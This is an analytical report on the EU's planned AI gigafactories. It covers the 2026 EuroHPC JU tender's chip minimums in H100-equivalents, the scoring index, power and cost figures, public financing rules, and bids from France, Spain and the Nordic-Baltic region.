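# EU AI gigafactories: chip counts, power, cost and the aim of training frontier models

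## What an AI gigafactory is and how the plan took shape

An AI gigafactory is a very large computing site for artificial intelligence. A consortium of companies builds and runs it, and the European Union and its member states buy a share of the computing time. The EU wants up to seven sites, and none exists yet. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that selects the consortia, opened a call for tenders at the end of July 2026. Bids for the three large sites were due on 3 December 2026, and those for the four medium-sized sites are due on 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, expects construction of the first site to start in 2027.

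When the Commission announced the plan in February 2025, it said the sites would be for training very large AI models. That is why each site is planned to have about 100,000 advanced chips, the best-known figure in the plan.

### Why large models need many chips in one place

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the process of finding suitable values for these parameters. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction with the text that actually came next, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Inference means running the finished model for its users.

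All of this consists of multiplying and adding decimal numbers in enormous quantities. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs thousands of these operations at once. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed for drawing images. The EU measures the size of a gigafactory against the H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia has sold since 2022. A site of 100,000 "H100-equivalents" has the performance of 100,000 H100s, whichever chips it uses.

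A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computing a training run takes, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Lucie 7B, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, is small by current standards. Its developers trained it on about 2.3 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The run took 574,564 hours of H100 time on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, spread over about three months, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). A single H100 would have needed about 66 years. In principle, 24,000 of them could finish in a day, and 100,000 in under six hours.

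Even far smaller models need many chips when the dataset is large. Researchers at the Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center in the United States started with a 120-million-parameter model and a small sample of their data on one GPU. They used 256 GPUs for a 350-million-parameter model and the full dataset, according to *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025).

The chips cannot each train a large model independently, partly because none has enough memory to hold it. Each chip in JUPITER, the German supercomputer that serves as the EU's benchmark, has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 21 such chips, and training needs several times as much again for intermediate values. Developers therefore split the model into slices, one or more to a chip, and the chips constantly pass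 results to one another. To speed up training, developers run many copies of the split model at once on different portions of the text. In the standard method, the copies combine their adjustments after every step so that they do not become different models. Because chips must wait for these exchanges, one slow connection can leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

This is why large training runs take place in a cluster, a set of chips that a fast network joins into one machine. Connections slow down with distance even within a single building. JUPITER's chips sit in groups of four, called nodes. Two chips in the same node exchange up to 300 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, whereas each of a node's four network adapters carries 25 gigabytes per second to the rest of the machine, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under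 Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Between cities, delays are longer and fast lines cost more. Developers can still train across several sites if the sites exchange results less often, but this complicates the run and can waste some of the computing. Inference is much easier to split across sites because each user's question can be answered separately, so ten sites of 10,000 chips can answer about as many questions as one site of 100,000.

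### AI factories and JUPITER

The gigafactories are named after, and measured against, the EU's existing AI factories, which are support centres for AI developers, each built around a public supercomputer. The EU has 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas" that offer remote access to a factory elsewhere, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The factories mainly serve start-ups, smaller companies and universities. The one at Jülich, in western Germany, focuses on fields such as health care, energy and finance and has about €55 million in funding, according to Fraunhofer's *Europe’s AI Booster*.

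Jülich is also home to JUPITER, the fastest supercomputer in Europe when it opened in September 2025. It contains 23,536 Nvidia "superchips", each of which pairs an H100 GPU with a general-purpose processor, according to *Jupiter State Of Matters* (von St. Vieth, 2025). Each superchip therefore counts as about one H100-equivalent, and EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put JUPITER at around 24,000. The Swiss machine Alps, on which researchers trained the Apertus language models, has 10,752 of the same superchips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

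JUPITER's speed in FLOP per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic being measured. In the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, it reaches 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second (one exaFLOP/s), which put it fifth in November 2026. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) reports more than 40 exaFLOP/s for AI applications. The AI figure is higher because the ranking tests arithmetic on long, precise numbers, while AI models can use shorter, less precise ones that the same chip processes much faster.

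JUPITER also illustrates the IT load, the electrical power available to the computing equipment. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists a consumption of 15.8 megawatts (MW). *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) reports that the operators cap each superchip at about 680 watts, although Nvidia designed it for 900 to 1,000. For 23,536 superchips, the cap gives a total of 16 MW, close to the listed figure. At full design power, the same chips would draw between 21 and 24 MW, so a chip count alone is not enough to determine how much power a site needs.

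The familiar claim that a gigafactory is four times the size of an AI factory is based on JUPITER, the largest AI factory. A gigafactory's 100,000 chips are about 4.2 times JUPITER's 24,000, but most of the other 18 AI factories are far smaller. The claim also compares gigafactories only with Europe's own public machines, so it doesn't show whether they meet the needs of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

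### From four sites to seven

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the gigafactories at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) described them as infrastructure "to train very large models" and compared them with CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, but gave no number of sites or chips. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), published the same day, specified four sites with around 100,000 chips each and a European fund of €20 billion to help pay for them. The fund was part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, of which investors and companies had already pledged €150 billion. The Commission quoted von der Leyen's phrase "a CERN for AI", which fits the idea of shared access better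 than the layout, because CERN's members pool their money in one laboratory, while the Commission proposed several sites from the start and counted on private investors for much of the cost.

Two months later the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) raised the number of sites to "up to 5". It also set a goal of models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters", the most ambitious technical goal of any document in the series. A model with one hundred trillion parameters would be about 14,000 times the size of Lucie 7B. The Commission invited interested companies to come forward and promised a formal call for the last quarter of 2025.

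By the June deadline, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, which were neither binding nor formal applications, for 60 sites in 16 member states. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the companies were ready to invest more than €230 billion, but that not all of it would materialise (Euronews, 2025). The respondents planned to buy at least three million GPUs of the latest generation, or about 39,000 per proposal on average, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). The total is a minimum and the Commission kept the individual proposals confidential, but the average suggests that many respondents planned for fewer than 100,000 physical chips.

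In December 2025 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, announced an agreement with the Commission to advise the projects and possibly finance them, according to the bank's *EIB Group and European Commission join forces to finance AI gigafactories* (2025). The Decoder's *EU plans five AI gigafactories with 100,000 high-performance AI chips* quotes the purpose in almost the same words as the Paris announcement.

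The promised call was late by then, partly because EuroHPC JU had no legal power to support gigafactories. The member states gave it that power in January 2026 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The Regulation defines an AI gigafactory as a large facility with enough capacity for every stage of a very large AI model's life, from development to inference for large numbers of users. The facility must combine computing capacity with storage, networking, secure cloud access, support services and a sustainable supply of energy and water. The definition doesn't specify a number of chips. The Regulation gives only a relative figure, in its non-binding introductory paragraphs (recitals), where the Council expects the next frontier models to require at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. The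 Council gives no calculation to support this figure. It also describes the AI factories as fit for "mainly middle-range" models. The Regulation allows a gigafactory to occupy several locations, in one or more countries, which complicates training, though the tender later required at least one full-scale site.

EuroHPC JU also needed a purchasing agreement with the member states before it could publish the call. By the time it answered questions ahead of the call, the date had slipped to "February 2026 or later". EuroHPC JU published the call on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase to strong interest the year before.

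| Step | Sites | Chips per site | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, announcement by the European Commission | four | "around 100 000 last-generation AI chips" | training "the most complex, very large, AI models" |
| April 2025, Action Plan of the European Commission | up to five | "exceeding 100,000 advanced AI processors" | to "develop and train complex AI models" |
| December 2025, bank agreement, as reported by The Decoder | up to five | about 100,000 of "the most advanced" chips | to "train the most complex, very large AI models" |
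| January 2026, Regulation of the Council of the European Union | none specified in the definition | none in the definition; three to four times the top AI factories in a recital | development through to large-scale inference |
| July 2026, tender of EuroHPC JU | up to seven | at least 75,000 (medium) or 100,000 (large) H100-equivalents at full size | development through to large-scale inference |

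The figure of 100,000 stayed the same throughout, but its meaning changed. In the Paris announcement, "last-generation" meant "latest", so the Commission was promising 100,000 of the newest chips. The tender instead sets the threshold in H100-equivalents. If a new chip does the work of two H100s, 50,000 of them are enough, and bidders need fewer chips with each faster generation. EuroHPC JU stresses that the unit is only a measure of scale and that it expects bidders to install the latest hardware. Even so, the minimum performance is now fixed relative to a chip from 2022, whereas under the original promise it would have risen as chips improved.

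The additional sites raise Europe's total capacity, which helps with inference and with the many smaller training jobs of companies and universities. They do little for a single very large training run, which depends mostly on the size of the biggest cluster. The gigafactories' stated purpose also broadened, from training alone to everything a model's developers and users might need. The tender still allows for training on the largest scale, since public buyers can ask for their computing time in one undivided block for exceptionally heavy workloads. The consortium only has to provide this "on a best-efforts basis" and must fit the request around its commercial customers' work.

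## What the 2026 tender requires: chips, power and timetable

EuroHPC JU divides the seven planned gigafactories into two lots and has each consortium build in two phases. The EU and the member states have committed money to Phase 1. Phase 2, the expansion to full size, depends on the next EU budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034.

| | Lot 1 (medium-scale) | Lot 2 (large-scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
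| Phase 1 minimum, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 2 minimum, including Phase 1 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Indicative power in Phase 1 | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Minimum IT load in Phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The Phase 1 minimums are modest. A medium-scale site can open with about the capacity of JUPITER, and a large-scale site with 1.7 times as much. EuroHPC JU rejects any bid without a credible and binding plan to reach both minimums, but the expansion can start only once the EU has the money for it.

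Only the three large-scale gigafactories have a minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents, though many descriptions of the plan still say every site will have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. Summaries often omit the unit. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), for instance, gives the minimums as 75,000 and 100,000 "advanced AI accelerators". The mistake is easy to make because EuroHPC JU itself writes "AI chips" in several places in the tender documents where it means H100-equivalents. All seven gigafactories together could meet their full-size minimums with fewer than 83,000 physical chips if they used the newest ones on EuroHPC JU's list.

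### How the index converts chips into H100-equivalents

To compare different chips, EuroHPC JU gives each type of chip an index score, with the H100 at 1. A bidder multiplies the number of chips by the score to get the number of H100-equivalents.

The score depends on how fast a chip works with numbers of different lengths. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes of memory, an 8-bit number one byte and a 4-bit number half a byte, so a chip can fetch more of the shorter ones per second. For each format, EuroHPC JU calculates a performance figure P:

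P = 1 / ( 1 / (I × BW / f) + 1 / C )

C is the chip's computing speed in that format, and BW is its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads data from its main memory. I is a fixed number of operations per byte read: 0.125 for 32-bit numbers, 0.25 for 16-bit, 0.5 for 8-bit and 1 for 4-bit. The factor f is 0.001 by default. The two fractions in the denominator represent the time a chip needs to fetch the data for one operation and the time it needs to carry it out. The formula adds these times as if the steps happened one after the other, so a chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory gets a lower score.

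EuroHPC JU describes f as the share of memory bandwidth that is usable in practice, about 0.1%. But the calculation divides the bandwidth by f, which makes it 1,000 times larger. This is still a reasonable model if a chip uses each number it fetches many times before fetching the next, as it can when multiplying large tables of numbers.

EuroHPC JU calculates the overall result as a weighted sum of the P values, then divides it by 501.08, the sum for the H100. Nvidia's H100 data sheet gives the figures needed to check that baseline: a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and the computing speeds below, in trillions of operations per second. These speeds exclude "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised figures.

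| Number format | Weight | I × BW / f | H100 speed (C) | P | Weight × P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 5% | 419 | 67 | 58 | 3 |
| 16-bit (BF16 and FP16) | 35% | 838 | 989 | 453 | 159 |
| 8-bit (FP8 and INT8) | 37.5% | 1,675 | 1,979 | 907 | 340 |
| 4-bit (FP4 and INT4) | 22.5% | 3,350 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 502 |

The total of 502 is within 0.2% of the official baseline. EuroHPC JU's method calls for speeds that a chip can sustain, but the baseline evidently comes from advertised peak speeds. A bidder who submits sustained speeds for an unlisted chip could therefore score lower than one who offers a comparable listed chip.

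The weights also understate how much short number formats affect the result. A chip typically runs twice as fast each time the numbers halve in length, so 8-bit arithmetic contributes 68% of the H100's result with a weight of only 37.5%.

### What 100,000 H100-equivalents means in real chips

EuroHPC JU publishes scores for eleven products, including Nvidia's "NVL72" systems, which are racks of 72 connected GPUs scored per GPU. Dividing the Phase 2 minimums by a product's score gives the number of physical chips a consortium would need if it used only that product.

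| Chip | Score | Chips for 75,000 units | Chips for 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 32,300 | 43,100 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.20 | 23,400 | 31,300 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 22,500 | 29,900 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 3.44 | 21,800 | 29,100 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 4.55 | 16,500 | 22,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | 11,000 | 14,700 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 7.26 | 10,300 | 13,800 |

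A large-scale gigafactory could therefore meet its full-size minimum with about 13,800 chips in 192 Vera Rubin racks. That is far fewer than the 23,536 chips in JUPITER, which the new site is supposed to exceed fourfold. The gigafactory's Phase 1 minimum of 40,000 units would take about 5,500 chips, or 77 racks.

The scores for Nvidia's B300 GPU are hard to explain. It gets 3.02 when sold singly and 4.55 in a GB300 rack, although the rack contains the same generation of GPU. The Rubin GPU scores almost the same either way, at 7.27 and 7.26. The formula has no term for the network between chips, so the gap for the B300 must come from the speeds that EuroHPC JU entered, which it doesn't publish. To reach 100,000 units, a bidder would need about 33,100 single B300s but only about 22,000 GPUs in GB300 racks.

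### Why the index can overstate training performance

The H100 cannot compute directly with 4-bit numbers, so the 22.5% of the weight given to 4-bit performance adds nothing to its result. Any newer chip that handles them gains a lead over the baseline unrelated to its 16-bit or 8-bit performance. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference, because a finished model can tolerate some rounding. Training is more sensitive because small errors can build up over many adjustments. Developers still do most training in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, though some runs now use 4-bit numbers for part of the work.

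Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 2.3 times as many as the H100, but its index score is 3.20. Without the 4-bit formats in the formula, its score would be about 2.3, so they account for nearly all of the difference. A consortium with 31,250 B200s would reach 100,000 H100-equivalents but have the 16-bit speed of only about 71,000 H100s.

The official score may be the more realistic one for a site that mostly serves finished models to users. But it is a poor guide to how large a model a site can train, partly because it leaves out the network and the amount of memory on each chip. EuroHPC JU assesses training separately. Bidders must report how long their system takes to train standard models to a set quality, using MLPerf, a widely used series of speed tests for AI hardware. They must also report how much of their chips' capacity they use during training,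 with a target above 85%. Together with similar tests for inference, these results can contribute at most 3 of the 100 points in the final ranking.

### Power: a minimum that newer chips outgrow

The power minimums suggest much larger sites than the chip minimums do. Lot 2's minimums of 150 MW and 100,000 H100-equivalents work out at 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent. JUPITER's listed consumption comes to about 0.7 kW per superchip, and newer chips need even less power for the same index score.

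EuroHPC JU's list gives the power of only one chip, AMD's MI455X, at 2,500 watts. Its score is 6.80 H100-equivalents, so it draws under 0.4 kW per H100-equivalent. The 14,700 chips needed to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 37 MW. If Nvidia's Rubin GPUs draw as much as AMD's chip, the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack need 180 kW, and those in 192 racks need 35 MW. General-purpose processors, networking and storage need additional power. If they add a third, which is only a rough assumption, each rack needs 240 kW and all 192 need 46 MW, less than a third of the required 150 MW.

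On the same assumptions, 150 MW could supply about 625 racks with 45,000 GPUs, or some 327,000 H100-equivalents. The real figure could be lower because EuroHPC JU's definition of IT load includes the mechanical and electrical systems that keep the computing equipment running, so cooling might take up part of the 150 MW. Even if a third of the power went to such systems, the rest would still power more than twice the minimum number of units.

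The chip minimum is nevertheless the stricter rule. EuroHPC JU makes it a condition of eligibility, whereas it considers power when awarding points and lets bidders propose a lower IT load if they justify it. A consortium using the newest chips could plausibly justify a lower load. One that builds the full 150 MW would have room for extra chips for commercial customers, or for more powerful generations later.

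Few bidders will have built anything as large as a gigafactory. The preliminary rules in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) required a consortium to have built and operated at least one AI site of 5 MW or more in the previous three years. That threshold is a thirtieth of the minimum power for a full-size Lot 2 gigafactory.

### Points for larger sites

EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to exceed the minimums by awarding points for size. In each phase, these points rise linearly from 5 at the minimum size to 25 at a cap. In Lot 1, the cap is 50,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 100,000 in Phase 2. In Lot 2, it is 70,000 in Phase 1 and 200,000 in Phase 2. A consortium can build more than that, but gets no further points or EU money for doing so.

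For Lot 2, the Phase 2 formula is P = 0.0002 × A − 15, where P is here the number of points and A the number of H100-equivalents. Doubling a site from 100,000 to 200,000 units earns 20 more points, which add 5 points out of 100 to the final score after weighting. A consortium can gain the same 5 points by raising Phase 1 from 40,000 to 70,000 units, with less than a third as many additional chips of the same type. The scoring thus favours capacity that is available early over a very large final site.

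Reaching 200,000 units would take about 27,500 GPUs in Vera Rubin racks. On the power assumptions above, they would draw around 92 MW, so even a site that earns full points for scale could fit within the 150 MW minimum.

### Bids with several sites

A multi-country bid can have no more than one site in each country. In any bid with several sites, at least one must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2. Lot 1 (medium-scale) requires only this, while Lot 2 (large-scale) also requires the sites to total at least 100,000. The largest site of a large-scale gigafactory therefore might not be any larger, or any better for training, than that of a medium-scale one. In a single-country bid, the EU buys its computing time only from the largest site.

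In an example from EuroHPC JU, a site with 75,000 units in one member state and a site with 50,000 in another would together qualify for Lot 2. To receive public money, the smaller site must have a very fast fibre connection to the main one and do something essential for it, such as providing backup, sharing workloads or handling specialised tasks.

The specifications don't make clear how EuroHPC JU would score this example. When awarding points for scale, it counts only publicly funded sites that are themselves large enough to be gigafactories, so a bid with sites of 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 units would count as 250,000. By the same rule, the bid with 75,000 and 50,000 units would count as 75,000, but the scoring scale for Lot 2 starts at 100,000.

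Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton are planning a bid that would spread computing capacity over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Because one site must have 75,000 units, an even split among the four countries would require at least 300,000 in total.

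### Timetable and later changes

The original deadline for all bids was 12 November 2026. In October the Commission postponed it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Having no bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, since they often submit complex bids at the last moment.

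On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline again, but only for Lot 1, which now closes on 4 February 2027. It said member states needed time to complete their national budget procedures and commit their share of the money. Consortia that had already begun or submitted a tender for either lot had to enter it again through new links. The content of the published call documents did not change.

Two weeks later, Economía Digital reported in *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips and pushing consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models. It expected this to complicate Spain's bid against Germany, Italy and Greece. EuroHPC JU's page for the call did not mention such a change on 24 November. Because the minimums are in H100-equivalents, a stricter rule on chip models would not by itself make the sites larger.

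When the call opened in July, Open Future reported that awards were expected in early 2027. The extension makes this schedule tight for Lot 1 because the evaluation cannot begin until February. After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to bring Phase 1 into operation and pass a technical audit. Public payments for computing time then run for five years.

Phase 2 has no fixed date. Once the additional money is available and EuroHPC JU formally starts the expansion, the consortium has up to 12 months to install the remaining chips. If a consortium signed in mid-2027, for example, Phase 1 would have to open by the end of 2028. If the expansion money arrived then, the site would have to reach full size by the end of 2029, about seven years after the H100 went on sale. A delay in the EU budget would push that date back.

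## What a gigafactory costs: the public money and three bids

EuroHPC JU estimates that developing, deploying and operating one gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion. Seven at that price would cost €28–35 billion, which is consistent with the €30 billion in most headlines. Telecompaper splits that total into just over €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion that the EU hopes to attract from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the money committed so far at only about €1 billion.

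### How the public money reaches a site

The EU and the member states agree to buy computing time at a fixed price instead of paying for construction. They pay in instalments over five years, starting when the site opens. The consortium has to finance the whole site before then and cover all its running costs. The €10 billion of public money is therefore future income, which investors or lenders have to advance to the consortia.

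In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with purchases of computing time as an alternative. The public share has hardly changed since then, but a grant can help pay for chips before they are running.

The EU limits its purchases to 17% of a site's IT CAPEX, the one-off cost of the computing equipment. This covers chips, storage, networking, racks with their cooling and power components, system software and the fibre link to the internet. It excludes the building, site preparation, general utilities and running costs. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to about 34% of IT CAPEX. Each lot also has a ceiling in euros:

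| | One Lot 1 site | One Lot 2 site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money in Phase 1 (firm) | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money in Phase 2 (up to) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| EU total | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |
| EU total plus equal national money | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |
| IT CAPEX needed to draw the EU total | €2.9 billion | €5.9 billion | €29.4 billion |

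The last row is the EU total divided by 0.17. A Lot 2 site needs €5.9 billion of computing equipment to receive its full €1 billion from the EU, which is more than EuroHPC JU's estimate for an entire site. If a site costs €5 billion, including €4 billion of computing equipment, the EU can pay at most €680 million. Receiving the full €5 billion across all seven sites would require €29.4 billion of equipment, leaving almost nothing of the €30 billion for buildings. Either the sites will cost more than €30 billion, or the public share will be less than €10 billion.

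Phase 2 accounts for four-fifths of the EU money. It requires the next EU budget, a successor to EuroHPC JU and a new financing decision, none of which exists yet.

The authorities are buying computing time as managed services rather than as bare chips. In Phase 1 of a Lot 2 site, 60% of that time goes to managed platforms on which researchers and developers train and run models, and 40% goes to ready-made services such as hosted models. In Lot 1, the split is even. The public money buys only a modest part of a site's capacity. A Lot 2 site with 40,000 H100-equivalents provides about 1.75 billion H100-equivalent hours in five years. At an assumed price of €2 per hour, the €400 million from the EU and member states would buy 200 million hours, or 11%. Managed services usually cost more than bare chips, so the real share could be smaller.

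### AION in France

AION is the largest of the three bids considered here. According to EDF (2026), its eight main partners are the telecoms groups Iliad and Orange, Iliad's cloud subsidiary Scaleway, the power company EDF, the investment firm Ardian, the supercomputer maker Bull, and the consultancies Capgemini and Artefact. Another 19 organisations support the bid, including the AI companies Hugging Face and LightOn.

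In 2025 Scaleway gave the planned size as more than 288,000 H100-equivalents and 200 MW. By May 2026 the plan had changed to a first phase of 100 MW and an eventual capacity of 1,000 MW, at a cost of nearly €10 billion, with the details still open (Maddyness, 2026). Iliad was prepared to commit €4 billion, which NEI Magazine describes as Scaleway's maximum investment in GPU clusters. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn*, which follows a Bloomberg report, gives the total as $10 billion, or about €8.6 billion at the exchange rate NEI Magazine uses.

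AION plans to spread the facility over several sites in France, but the Bloomberg report did not name them or break down the financing. France is taking part in Lot 1, according to Agence Europe, so AION's deadline is probably 4 February 2027, and the EU would buy at most €500 million of computing time from it. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France plans to contribute €100 million, the match that Phase 1 requires. The firm public money would then be €200 million, or 2% of the project's cost. The Phase 2 maximum would raise the public share to 10%.

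Lot 1 also gives AION little reason to build at the size it announced. Points for scale stop at 100,000 H100-equivalents, so nearly two-thirds of the planned 288,000 would earn the consortium no points. AION would build those only if it expected commercial customers to pay for them.

AION may also face a French competitor. A consortium called ÆTHER was in advanced talks about two campuses near Strasbourg, according to ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026).

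### Móra la Nova in Spain

The Spanish bid is for a site at Móra la Nova, a small town in southern Catalonia. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists the partners as the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, the state technology investor SETT and the Catalan government. Multiverse Computing also supports the AION bid.

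Press reports put the site's initial capacity at 54 MW, with an option to expand to 179 MW, and the budget at about €4 billion. Telefónica would provide 10–15% of the capital, or €400–600 million. The power figures suit a large-scale gigafactory, since 54 MW is slightly above the indicative range for Phase 1 of Lot 2 and 179 MW exceeds the 150 MW minimum for Phase 2. The budget fits less easily. Even if all €4 billion went on computing equipment, the EU could buy no more than €680 million of computing time.

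Agence Europe does not list Spain among the Lot 1 countries, which suggests that the Spanish bid was due on 3 December. In late September, Economía Digital reported that the consortium was far from meeting the EU's deadlines, although the Commission later gave bidders three more weeks. The list of consortia that submitted a Lot 2 bid on time does not yet appear to be public.

### AI Gigafactory Northern in the Nordic and Baltic countries

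Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced their consortium on 16 November 2026. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) lists the sites as Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and an unspecified location in Sweden. Nokia would supply the network connecting the sites, and the cloud companies Nscale and Verda would provide platforms for training and running models. An earlier Finnish plan had placed the gigafactory in Kajaani, next to the LUMI supercomputer.

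The consortium does not appear to have published a chip count, a power capacity or a cost, so only the tender's minimums give an idea of how large its gigafactory would be. Finland is on the Lot 1 list, so the consortium would have until February to settle the details.

The EU divides its money among the sites of such a bid in proportion to their chips, unless several sites reach full size. If Oulu had 75,000 H100-equivalents and the other three sites had 10,000 each, Oulu would receive €357 million of a maximum EU contribution of €500 million, and the others about €48 million each. The four governments could share the matching payment, which makes a gigafactory more affordable for small countries such as Estonia and Latvia.

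German companies are also preparing bids. Polarise (2026), a cloud provider based in Düsseldorf, announced in August that it would bid as part of a consortium.

### Cost per chip and per megawatt

The table roughly compares the tender's estimate, AION and Móra la Nova. The costs of €4 billion for a minimum-size Lot 1 site and €5 billion for a minimum-size Lot 2 site are assumptions, because EuroHPC JU gives a single cost range for both.

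| Project | Cost | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost per H100-equivalent | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender, Lot 1 minimum | €4 billion | 75,000 | 120 MW | €53,000 | €33 million |
| Tender, Lot 2 minimum | €5 billion | 100,000 | 150 MW | €50,000 | €33 million |
| AION | €10 billion | 288,000 | 200 MW | €35,000 | €50 million |
| Móra la Nova, expanded | €4 billion | – | 179 MW | – | €22 million |

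These figures cover different things. EuroHPC JU's estimate includes operation as well as construction. The reports on AION and Móra la Nova give totals without separating chips, buildings and running costs. The AION row combines a size from 2025 with a cost from 2026. If the €10 billion covers only the 100 MW first phase, that is €100 million per MW. It can hardly cover the full gigawatt, which would cost €33 billion at the tender's rate. The €4 billion for Móra la Nova may cover only the first 54 MW, at €74 million per MW.

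AION looks cheap per H100-equivalent and expensive per MW because it plans to fit more computing into each megawatt. It allows about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 in the tender's minimums. Chips are usually the largest expense at an AI site, so using all the available power for modern chips raises the cost per MW. A low cost per MW can mean that much of the site will be empty at first, or that the budget leaves out some of the chips.

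AION's rate also suggests how large a site must be to receive the maximum EU contribution. At €35,000 per H100-equivalent, €5.9 billion buys about 170,000 of them. This figure is low because AION's cost probably includes buildings, which do not count towards the 17%. A consortium that builds only the Lot 2 minimum of 100,000 is therefore unlikely to receive the full €1 billion.

### Power supply and grid connections

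AION has the clearest plan for its electricity. EDF would supply low-carbon power, mainly from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, and direct connections to the high-voltage grid. Generation is not the obstacle, because running 200 MW all year takes about 1.75 terawatt-hours, or 0.3% of the 515 terawatt-hours of low-carbon electricity that EDF produced in 2025. At an assumed price of €60 per megawatt-hour, this would cost about €105 million a year, or about 1% of a €10 billion investment.

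A grid connection can take longer to arrange than the chips. The power supply must be fully working within the 18 months allowed to open Phase 1, but new high-voltage connections in Europe often take several years. A site that already has a connection, or can use one at a nearby power station or factory, therefore has a large advantage. The 54 MW planned for Móra la Nova would be enough for Phase 1 if the connection is ready in time, but the expansion needs another 125 MW. The Swedish part of AI Gigafactory Northern is at the greatest risk of delay because the consortium has not yet chosen a location, which it must do before it can complete a grid connection.

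### Buying American chips

The gigafactories will depend largely on American processors. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the US chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but BTW Media points out that these are neither orders nor guarantees of delivery. Each consortium has to buy its own chips and negotiate the price and delivery date, in competition with cloud companies that order far more.

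EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to introduce European chips by Phase 2, if the bidders consider them mature enough. It is stricter about software, and expects European-controlled cloud and AI software to be in use within four years of opening. AION's supporters include two European chip designers, VSORA and SiPearl. However, Scaleway (2026) announced in October that it would install AMD's MI355X GPUs in its latest supercomputer, a commercial project in Sweden that is separate from the bid.

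The tender's sovereignty rules mostly concern who runs a site and which country's courts have authority over its data. They do not end the dependence on American suppliers, whose chips remain subject to US export law.

### Can the EU create enough demand?

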